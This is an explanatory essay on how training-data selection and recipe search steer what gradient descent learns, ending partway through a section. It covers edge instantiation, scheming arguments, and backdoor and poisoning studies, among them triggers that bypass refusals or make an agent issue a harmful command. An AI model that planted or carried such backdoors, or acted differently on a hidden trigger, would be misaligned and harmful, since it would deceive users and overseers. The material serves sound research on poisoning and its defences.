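# How the choice of training data steers what gradient descent learns, and what an agent that searches over training recipes can do with it

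## What does gradient descent decide, and what does the person or program choosing the data decide?

In machine learning, engineers build a program from examples instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. To make a modern AI model, they set up a large adjustable function, collect training data, and run gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the function until its outputs fit the data. Changing the examples changes the model, sometimes in ways nobody expected.

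Some people argue that models trained by gradient descent are safe from the strange, extreme solutions that AI theorists have long feared from powerful optimizers, because gradient descent itself determines what a model learns. Others reply that a person or program still chooses the data, and can choose it according to the model it will produce. AI agents now make some of these choices by running experiments and keeping what scores well.

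### Weights, loss and gradient descent

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, defines a weight as the strength of one connection between units. A large model has billions of weights, which together determine what it does with an input. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is noise.

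Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, and that measure is the loss. For a model that predicts numbers, the loss is often the average squared gap between the prediction and the correct value. For a language model it is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the word that really comes next. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how steeply a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

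w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L(w) for the gradient (the list of slopes, one per weight) and η for the step size. The procedure repeats this step many thousands of times. Large training runs estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is less accurate but takes far less computation. This variant is called stochastic gradient descent. The rule uses no information about where the examples came from or why someone included them.

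Developers train language models in stages. They first collect data, remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and adjust the balance of topics. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose, such as a collection of radiological images. Researchers who study data choice often work on fine-tuning because it is cheap. The *Report* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger models.

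Attackers can also choose training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls attacks on a model at the training stage poisoning. A poisoned example is one that someone has placed in the training data to cause a chosen behaviour, and ordinary examples are called clean. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. NIST traces the first backdoor attack to BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. The update rule handled the patch like any other pattern that lowered the loss. NIST also reports a result from Khaddaj and colleagues that, without some further assumption about the attack,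 nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Let r stand for a training recipe, meaning everything that someone fixes before a training run: the data, their proportions and order, the loss, the optimizer (the particular version of gradient descent) and its settings. Write A for the training procedure, so that A(r) is the model that recipe r produces. Training involves some randomness, in the starting weights for instance, but if the recipe includes the random seed then A is a function in the strict sense. Now suppose that someone has a score S for finished models, which could be accuracy on an exam or anything else measurable. The inner loop is gradient descent, adjusting the weights under one recipe. The outer loop is the choice among recipes according to the models they produce:

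choose r in R to maximise S(A(r))

where R contains every recipe open to the searcher. A recipe searcher is whoever or whatever runs this outer loop, whether a person, a program or an AI agent. The two loops pursue different quantities. The inner one lowers the loss on the data, the outer one raises S, and S need not appear anywhere in the data.

Mathematicians call this nesting of one optimization problem inside another bilevel programming, and it is routine in machine learning. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the most common use, in which the outer problem selects training settings and S is performance on held-out examples that the inner loop never uses. Without that separation, the outer loop would favour settings that overfit the training loss. The protection weakens with reuse, because a searcher who tries many recipes against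 the same held-out examples starts to select recipes that happen to suit those particular examples.

The outer choice can also be the training data. In *Sampling Imbalanced Data with Multi-objective Bilevel Optimization* (2025), the outer loop resamples the training set to get good results both on a rare class and on average, and the inner loop trains a model to completion on each candidate set. In game theory terms, the outer loop is the leader and the inner loop is the follower, because the choice of sample comes first and can account for how training will respond. The method also lets its user replace the outer objective. NIST describes poisoning attacks that solve the same two-level problem with the opposite objective, searching for training examples that maximize the finished model's error.

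The choice of data can steer training even when every label is correct, and the methods for optimizing that choice aren't limited to small models. *Learning where to learn* (2025) assumes an oracle that returns the true answer for any input, and optimizes only the distribution from which the inputs are drawn. The best-fitting model can depend on that distribution in a highly nonlinear way, which makes the best distribution hard to find. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) cites a method, ScaleBiO, that uses bilevel optimization to reweight language-model training data at the scale of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers also run outer loops by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, they typically alternate between post-training, the refinement stage that includes fine-tuning, and tests until the model meets their specifications.

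A searcher can obtain only the models in its reachable set, {A(r) : r in R}, which contains every trained model that some recipe available to the searcher would produce. Someone who may only drop examples from a fixed pool has a smaller reachable set than someone who may write new examples. Security researchers already use a version of this idea to study defenses against attackers who tamper with training data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) considers every dataset that an attacker could make from a given one by adding or removing up to n examples, and follows training step by step to compute bounds on all the weights that could result.

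Searchers also differ in how they move through R. A blind sweep tries recipes at random or on a fixed grid, without using earlier results to choose later recipes. An informed search chooses the next recipe using earlier results, gradients or an understanding of the learner. If both have the same R, they have the same reachable set, but what they find before the money runs out may differ greatly.

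### Edge instantiation, and why gradient descent seems to escape it

The fear of extreme solutions is called edge instantiation, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, is among its main proponents. The hypothesis is that even when a score gives high ratings to ordinary, easily recognised cases of something, searching a large space for the highest score will tend to find an extreme case that the designers did not have in mind. Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the real maximum would be a universe tiled with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the score counts smiles, smaller faces leave room for more of them, so the search shrinks faces to the smallest size that still counts, even though size is not part of the score.

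The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. Vague instructions are therefore only part of the problem. A machine that picked at random among all the things that count as smiles might produce something odd, but one that picks the maximum is pulled toward odd results every time. Forbidding one extreme may not help much, since the maximum over the remaining options is likely to be at another extreme.

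Yudkowsky framed this worry for an agent that looks over possible plans and takes the one with the top score. Gradient descent instead starts from one setting of the network's weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce its error on the training data, without listing or ranking candidate models. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, a tongue-in-cheek essay that gives neural networks a deliberately dull new name, describes them as a curve-fitting technique. On this picture, a network fitted to photographs of smiling people becomes a recogniser of roughly such photographs, not of molecular faces. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others, is a slightly less clear case because the inner loop itself pushes toward a score, though it still does so by local steps from wherever the model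 already is.

A recipe searcher, by contrast, does pick the top-scoring option, because it maximises S(A(r)). Its options are trained models instead of plans, and it can't write their weights directly, so it has to accept whatever model gradient descent produces from a recipe. People who agree about how gradient descent works can still disagree about where this search leads. If every model in the reachable set is ordinary, the best-scoring one will be ordinary too, however hard anyone searches. But if the set contains strange models that score well, a good enough search will tend to find them, even though an ordinary training run produced each one.

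### A straight line through a curve

In a simple example, the true function is y = x² and the available data are its seven points at whole-number x from −3 to 3. The learner can fit only straight lines, y = mx + c, and uses least squares to pick the one with the smallest average squared error. The searcher can choose which of the seven points the learner sees but can't alter them.

With all seven points the left and right halves cancel. The slope is 0 and the learner draws the flat line y = 4, the average height of the points. With just two points, at x = a and x = b, the line passes through both, and its slope is

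(b² − a²) / (b − a) = a + b

So −3 and 3 give slope 0, 0 and 1 give slope 1, and 1 and 3 give slope 4. Selection alone can produce any whole-number slope from −5 to 5, even though every training point is accurate.

If the searcher scores models by how steeply the line rises, it picks the points at x = 2 and x = 3, and the inner loop fits a line to them. Starting from m = 0 and c = 0, the average squared error on those two points is 48.5. The slopes of the loss are −35 for m and −13 for c, so a first step with η = 0.01 moves m to 0.35 and c to 0.13, and the error falls to about 35.6. After about ten thousand such steps, the learner is within about a hundredth of m = 5 and c = −6. The training loss is then almost zero, but the average squared error of y = 5x − 6 on all seven points is 212, compared with 12 for the flat line. At x = −3, the steep line gives −21, while the true value is 9. This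 is a small example of edge instantiation, because the winning points sit at the very end of the range. If the pool ran from −10 to 10, the searcher would pick 9 and 10 and get a slope of 19.

Of the 120 ways to choose two or more of the seven points, only one gives slope 5. Trying all 120 would find it, but a searcher who knows the a + b rule can write it down immediately.

No selection of three or more points can give a fitted slope above 5. The least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of points, with each pair weighted by the square of its horizontal distance, so it cannot exceed the slope of the steepest pair. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) uses this formula to explain what a fitted slope means when the true relationship is curved. The points 0, 1 and 3, for instance, have pairwise slopes 1, 3 and 4 with weights 1,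 9 and 4, which gives a fitted slope of 44/14, or about 3.14.

Statisticians have long known about this effect. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) fits a line to y = x² plus random noise, and finds a slope of 0 if x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, a slope of 1 if x runs from 0 to 1, and a slope of −1 if x runs from −1 to 0. Buja and colleagues state that the slope depends on which x-values the data contain if and only if the true relation is not a straight line. If the true relation were y = 2x, any selection of two or more points would give a slope of 2, and the searcher could not change it. In the textbook's example, the selection matters only because a straight line cannot represent the true curve.

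The same mismatch limits what the searcher can achieve, because no selection of points makes this learner fit a curve. If the searcher could also falsify the y-values, it could use two points to produce any sloping or flat line, but the result would still be a line.

A large neural network can draw very complicated curves, so it has no ceiling as simple as this one. Many settings of its weights can also fit the same data, which leaves gradient descent something to decide. The same can happen with a line. Two different points leave only one best line, and any sound fitting method will find it. But if the only data point is (2, 4), infinitely many lines fit perfectly, and gradient descent starting from m = 0 and c = 0 arrives at y = 1.6x + 0.8, the line with the smallest m² + c². A learner's preference among equally good fits is called its inductive bias. *BLADE* (2026), a method that adjusts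 the weighting of language-model training data while a small stand-in model trains, relies on this bias in its mathematical argument. The argument is that stochastic gradient descent from a fixed starting point follows one smallest-norm solution, so the outer loop has a definite response to work with. The bias narrows what can come out of training, but it also makes A(r) more predictable, which helps whoever is choosing r.

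## Why might gradient descent be thought to settle the outcome by itself?

Most functions that would fit a large network's training examples give nonsense on new inputs, yet trained networks mostly don't. Something besides the fit to the data must therefore favour sensible functions. People who expect gradient descent to keep models ordinary start their argument from this.

### A bias toward simple functions

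Suppose someone fills in a network's weights at random, over and over, without any training. Each setting of the weights computes some function, and many different settings compute the same one. Write P(f) for the share of random settings that compute the function f. Earlier work had found that this share is vastly larger for simple functions than for complicated ones. Now keep only the settings that happen to get every example in a training set D right. Among those, the share that computes f is

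P(f | D) = P(f) / P(D) if f fits D, and 0 otherwise

where P(D) is the total share of random settings that fit D. Gradient descent does not appear in this formula, but Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found that training follows it closely.

In their main experiment, they trained a network to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They repeated the training a million times from different random starting weights, always on the same 10,000 images. They stopped each run once the network got all of those images right, then recorded its answers on 100 new ones. They counted each pattern of 100 answers as a separate function. There are about 10³⁰ possible patterns, and more than half of them contain between 47 and 53 mistakes. Yet a few tens of patterns accounted for 90% of the trained networks.

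Random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers estimated P(f | D) with a Gaussian process, a standard approximation for very wide networks, and drew a million samples from that as well. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples.

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions comes mainly from the way weights map to functions, and only secondarily from the optimizer. Training would still favor simple functions, so this is about as reassuring as if the preference came mainly from gradient descent. The evidence comes from small networks and binary classification, because the number of possible functions grows too fast to sample them on a large test set.

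Supporters often add that separately trained models develop similar internal representations, the patterns of activity a network uses to encode its inputs. The digit experiment did not test this, because it compared only answers, and two networks can produce the same answers through different internal computations. Still, a million random starts led mostly to a few dozen functions, so the starting weights mattered little on this task.

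Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use the same tendency against a well-known argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other aim later. The argument is that far more aims would lead an AI to scheme than would make it behave well for the right reasons. Belrose and Pope apply this reasoning to arithmetic. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. The number of functions that get those 992 problems right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions fail on other sums. If counting functions were a good guide, the network should have failed too, but it generalized to new sums.

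In the discussion under the essay, Evan Hubinger and others replied that a proper count gives simple functions more weight, because more parameter settings or programs correspond to them. Such a count doesn't predict failure at addition, but it also doesn't guarantee that the simplest function that fits is the one the developers wanted.

### Small steps that follow the examples

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner compares the loss to a chisel, which gradient descent uses to shape the model through many small cuts, one for each batch of examples. The loss doesn't have to describe the finished model's goals, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue.

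Turner contrasts this with an agent that looks for whichever plan a grader rates highest. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, such an agent aims for a high estimate rather than for diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. Gradient descent doesn't search for such plans. If a video game has a glitch that awards a million points after 300 exact moves, and the learner never happens to make those moves, no update pushes it toward the glitch, however many points the glitch awards. Turner tentatively conjectures that edge instantiation is an artifact of assuming that agents must maximise a grader's output.

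### Keeping the bias and changing the data

The case for simplicity amounts to a rule: choose the simplest f consistent with D. In symbols,

f*(D) = the f with the smallest K(f), among all f that fit D

where K(f) measures whatever kind of complexity the learner's inductive bias disfavours. The bias ranks the functions that fit a given dataset. A different dataset leaves a different list of functions to rank, and so it can put another function first.

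For example, suppose the true function is y = x³ and the learner picks the lowest-degree polynomial that passes through all its training points. Unlike the straight-line learner, this one can fit any set of points. From the points at x = −1, 0 and 1 it learns y = x, since all three lie on that line. From the points at x = 0, 1 and 2 it learns y = 3x² − 2x. It learns y = x³ only when it has all four points. Every point is accurate and the preference for low degree never changes, but the three learned functions give 3, 21 and 27 at x = 3.

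The bias toward simple functions still restricts what the searcher can get. The 15 ways to select one or more of the four points produce only 12 different functions, none above degree 3. A searcher who could also falsify the y-values could produce any polynomial up to degree 3 from the same four x-values. Anything more complicated would require more points, because a polynomial of degree k takes at least k + 1. The bias therefore limits which functions the searcher can reach when the data are limited, and raises the number of examples a complicated function requires when they aren't.

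Langosco and colleagues reported a case of this kind in 2023. They trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Both behaviours fitted the training data. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites this as evidence that networks generalize well, since the agent could have learned some bizarre rule that happened to match the altered episodes. That is a fair point, and encouraging for a developer who knows what to fix. But the learner was the same both times, and a small change in the data changed its behaviour.

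Bad data can also make the outcome much less predictable. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels in the digit experiment, the functions found in both samples made up 99.3% of the predicted ones but only 24.3% of those that training produced. They used 50 test images this time, which should have made agreement easier. The trained networks misclassified 13.4% of the test images on average, against a predicted 5.8%. Mingard and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which networks perfectly fitted randomised labels for a collection of photographs, using only moderately more computation than they needed for the correct labels. The randomised labels followed no sensible rule, so gradient descent arrived at a function that was useless on new photographs.

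Belrose and Pope describe a more deliberate case, in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a second set of examples. The resulting networks got nearly all the original training examples right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary training run scored 98.5% on the new examples. The bad networks' weights were quite close to those of the good ones. Belrose and Pope rightly say this shows how reliably ordinary training avoids the bad solutions around it. But gradient descent also produced the bad networks, under a different recipe. Since rewarding wrong answers to a two-way question is much like training on flipped labels, someone who controlled only the data could probably have done the same.

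The inductive bias is real, but it doesn't settle the outcome alone, and the main writers on this side don't say that it does. Belrose and Pope write that gradient descent shapes AIs to mimic a training data distribution, and Turner describes gradients as coming from the data. He thinks the hard problem is controlling how a network generalizes from the signals its trainers give it. His argument about graders may even count against the outer loop, which maximizes a grader's output, because he is 95% confident that such graders can be fooled. But he has in mind a superintelligent agent choosing among plans, not a searcher who has to work through gradient descent.

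### Equal scores and different models

Even a fixed dataset may not determine what gradient descent learns. D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2020, calling it underspecification. Models with equal test scores could behave differently when conditions changed. The choice of optimizer is one source of such differences, and several groups have studied it since.

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much the share prices of large US companies would fluctuate the next day. They compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with two popular variants, Adam and Muon. To rule out chance, they started each pair of optimizers from the same weights and fed them the same data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two optimizers' predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those from repeated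 runs of a single optimizer. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Share portfolios built from the forecasts had similar risk-adjusted returns, but the amount of trading differed by up to 58%.

This seems to conflict with the digit experiments, in which the choice of optimizer made only a slight difference. The data may partly explain this. Functions that fit ten thousand clean images of digits differ little, whereas share prices are so noisy that many different functions predict them about equally badly. The experiment with randomised labels fits this explanation. The differences on digits weren't always negligible either. When Mingard and colleagues trained with Adam, raising the number of images per update from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

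Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, offer one reason why different optimizers lead to different functions. In the simplified networks they analyse, plain gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and then the weaker ones in turn. Muon, which DeepSeek used for its V4 model, evens out each update across directions, so the network learns strong and weak patterns together. To test this on a less simplified network, they added a single bright pixel to each digit image, at a position that gave away the digit. They then tested the trained networks on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The SGD network relied more on the handwriting, and the Muon network relied more on the pixel. But when they made the pixel brighter in training, the Muon network was better at recognising the handwriting. Which optimizer better learns the intended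 pattern therefore depends on the data, because the data determine which pattern is strongest.

In another task, the researchers trained a network with seven input sources and seven output sources on only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and a simplified version of Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right outputs for the other 35, while the one trained with simplified Muon had memorised the 14.

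Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that, for a broad class of networks, different optimizers favour different solutions. Training a classifier tends to maximise its margin, which is roughly how clearly it separates the classes relative to the size of its weights. For gradient descent, that size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, while for Adam it is the largest single weight.

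The step size matters too. With large enough steps, training settles at the edge of stability, the border between updates that converge and updates that diverge. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) took training runs that had just reached this border and split each in two, halving the step size in one branch. When the task was to tell cars from trucks, the branch with the larger steps learned atypical and mislabelled images faster, but typical images and those near the boundary between the classes more slowly. With cats and dogs, the images near the boundary benefited most from the larger steps.

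These settings are all part of the recipe, so a searcher can choose them along with the data. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers deliberately choose optimizers for the kind of solution they favour, much as they already choose network designs.

### Breeding instead of evolution

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare gradient descent with natural selection. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans use contraception, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to miss its target in a similar way. Some critics think selective breeding is a better comparison, because developers choose what a model encounters and what they reward, just as breeders choose the conditions their animals live in and which of them reproduce. On this view, dogs are a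 fairly encouraging precedent, since most breeds rarely attack people unprompted and the exceptions are mainly those that people selected for aggression.

The comparison also supports the worry about extreme solutions, because a breeder runs an outer loop. Breeders can select for friendliness, but they can also select for aggression or for a trait that looks good in a show ring. Some flat-faced dogs struggle to breathe because breeders kept choosing flatter faces. Biology limits what breeders can achieve, and inductive bias limits a recipe searcher in a similar way, but within those limits the result depends on what the searcher selects for.

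Breeding is also slow and imprecise compared with training. A breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear and then for the next generation to grow up. A recipe searcher can write new examples at any time, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights in response. Developers, and anyone else who can choose the recipe, therefore have much finer control than breeders do.

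## How few training examples can change what a model does?

Large language models train on trillions of tokens, so anyone writing new examples can supply only a tiny fraction of the data. Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. Zhang and colleagues, for example, planted backdoors in 2024 by poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining set. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, larger training sets are harder to poison because the attacker must supply more documents. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

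Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. At every model size they tried, 250 documents were enough for the attack to work.

### The same 250 documents at every size

They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size got about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for making good use of a given amount of computation, so the largest models learned from 260 billion tokens. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that ratio, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times.

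The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The team picked it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, so it is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but 100 documents were too few to plant the behaviour.

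The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share of the largest training set was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-weight model trained on its standard 12 billion tokens, the share was more than 20 times as large (0.0035%), but the result was much the same. Models of different sizes also picked up the behaviour at similar points in training, after a similar number of poisoned documents. So two almost identical recipes can produce models that behave completely differently on some inputs.

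To test other mixtures with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a published copy saved halfway through its training. They planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch was less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the switch and each batch gives only one update, however many poisoned examples it contains.

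The stage of pretraining hardly mattered. The model learned the switch within about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, whether it started from a copy saved about a quarter of the way, halfway or almost all the way through pretraining. One poisoned model's scores on eight standard tests stayed within a percentage point of the original's, so those tests would not have revealed the change.

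The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German behaviour, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

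The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on other parts of the recipe. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the step-size setting sixteenfold cut the number from 90 to 20. Placement mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Poisoned examples worked best when they were spread evenly through the Llama data. If they all came first, the clean examples that followed mostly erased their effect. Placing them all last worked with 100 or more, unless the step size had shrunk to almost nothing by then.

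### Why more clean data may not dilute a trigger

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives gradient descent little reason to change what the model does when the trigger appears. A model with just two weights, u and v, shows how this works. Let t be 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let the model give the unwanted output with probability

σ(u + vt), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

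Let y be 1 if a training example shows the unwanted output and 0 if it shows an ordinary one. With the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, the slopes for one example are

for u: σ(u + vt) − y

for v: (σ(u + vt) − y) × t

On a clean example t is 0, so the slope for v is zero, and even a million clean examples don't change v. On a poisoned example t and y are both 1, so the slope is negative and gradient descent raises v. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) derives a slope of the same form for a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase.

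Clean examples do have an indirect effect. They lower u, which also counts when the trigger is present, so v has to rise further to overcome it. But as the model gets better on clean inputs, σ(u) approaches zero and each further clean example lowers u by less, so u eventually falls only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of clean examples. The number of poisoned examples needed should therefore grow slowly.

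In the Llama experiments it grew more slowly still. Souly and colleagues used a program that searches for simple formulas, and it fitted this one to their results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. To keep the success rate the same while n goes from 1,000 to 100,000, k has to rise by log(5/3) / log(1/0.86), or about 3.4. So a hundred times as much data calls for three or four more poisoned examples. Other formulas would fit nearly as well, and nobody should trust this one far outside the range of the experiments.

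In a real network, the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so training on clean data can disturb a backdoor even if the trigger never appears. Continued training on clean data alone gradually made the poisoned Pythia models' switch to German less reliable.

### When the percentage does matter

The two-weight model gives a different result without a trigger. Suppose a fraction f of the examples show the unwanted output, and the rest show ordinary outputs for the same kinds of input. Then t is always 0, and the average slope for u is σ(u) − f. Training settles where σ(u) = f, so the model gives the unwanted output with probability f. Adding only clean data lowers this probability, but doubling both the poisoned and the clean data leaves it unchanged.

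Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found this pattern in a real model. Using a variant of subliminal learning, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 on answers with a faint slant in favour of Catholicism, and asked it in 50 ways to name its favourite things. A mixture of 2,000 slanted and 3,000 clean examples was about as effective as one of 4,000 slanted and 6,000 clean. Slanted examples make up 40% of both mixtures, but the second has twice as many of them. The researchers note that this contrasts with Souly and colleagues' finding.

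A reader of their companion post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), suggested how to reconcile the two results. Every clean example pushes against a general change of attitude, because such a change affects answers to ordinary questions, but clean examples don't push against a response to a rare trigger that never appears in them. This explanation also fits another of the team's findings, that strongly slanted examples had more effect when the other half of the dataset was weakly slanted than when it was clean. Neither team tested it directly by planting the same behaviour with and without a trigger and varying only the clean data, but it is simple and agrees with both sets of results.

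Poisoned data can also make a model worse in general, without any trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share and the constants C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. In a smooth, well-behaved problem, a would be 2, because a small share of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of the distance. Doubling the share would then quadruple the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan tentatively suggest that this is because rare examples carry much of what a model learns, and training stops before the model has absorbed all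 of it.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that small amounts of poisoned data failed even with a trigger. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. In the poisoned comparisons, the prompt contained a trigger and the label favoured the more harmful answer.

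Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to about 43%. But the final language model became generally harmful in response to the trigger only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned.

Dilution is a poor explanation here, because the clean comparisons did not contain the trigger. The training method probably matters more. Souly and colleagues trained the model directly on text that displayed the planted behaviour. In reinforcement learning, as with Turner's video-game glitch, a reward has no effect until the model happens to earn it, and a small number of poisoned prompts gives it little chance to do so. Rando and Tramèr's target was also broader, since their trigger was meant to unlock harmful answers on any subject. When they poisoned only conversations about murder, 3% was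 enough, though the effect mostly stayed within that subject.

Their experiments also don't show whether the effect depends on the share of poisoned prompts (5%) or the number (2,100), because the dataset was always the same size. The results weakly suggest that the share matters. Two passes through the data with 3% poisoned gave a weaker effect than one pass with 5%, although the model was trained on poisoned prompts about 2,550 times instead of 2,130. But those 2,550 were 1,275 prompts used twice, which may teach a model less than 2,130 different ones.

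### Are larger models easier to change?

Early results were mixed on whether larger models are easier to poison. In 2023, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion weights to follow instructions, and used 100 poisoned examples to make them treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. On tasks it had not trained on, the smallest model misclassified about 40% of negative texts, and the two larger models misclassified nearly all of them. Even when every poisoned example had a correct label, 100 of them produced an error rate of 55.6%. But when the researchers tried to make the models fail at any task that mentioned James Bond, the largest model was the most resistant. Its scores fell by 25.0 points on average, compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

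Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, thought three sizes of one model too few to show whether larger models are easier to poison. They tested 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, and fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models were generally quicker to learn to answer harmful requests and to express a political bias. They also seemed quicker to learn to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year, but that trend was not statistically significant. In Google's Gemma-2 family, larger models were less affected. The researchers could not tell whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually robust or the smallest one was unusually easy to change.

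Later work mostly supports the trend. Draganov and colleagues tried to make three sizes of Gemma-3 favour each of 30 public figures, and succeeded for more of the figures in the larger models. Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, though that is a narrow range of sizes.

The largest effect of model size comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to operate a command line. The poison was meant to make the models issue a particular harmful command when a trigger appeared. The share of test prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts was 13.1% for the model with 600 million weights, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4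 billion. The amount of data and the share of poison were the same for all three, so neither can explain the difference.

This complicates the 250-document result a little, because the larger models in that study also trained on more clean data. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned document, which would offset any dilution by the clean data. But Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of data while keeping model size fixed, and the amount of clean data still made little difference. They tested from half to double the standard amount in pretraining, and a hundredfold range in fine-tuning.

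### Harder behaviours and later training

The figure of 250 poisoned examples is for a simple behaviour, measured before the further training that turns a pretrained model into a product. Producing gibberish takes no skill, and the models that switched to German could already write some German. The poisoned examples linked an existing ability to a new cue, which is probably much easier than teaching a new one.

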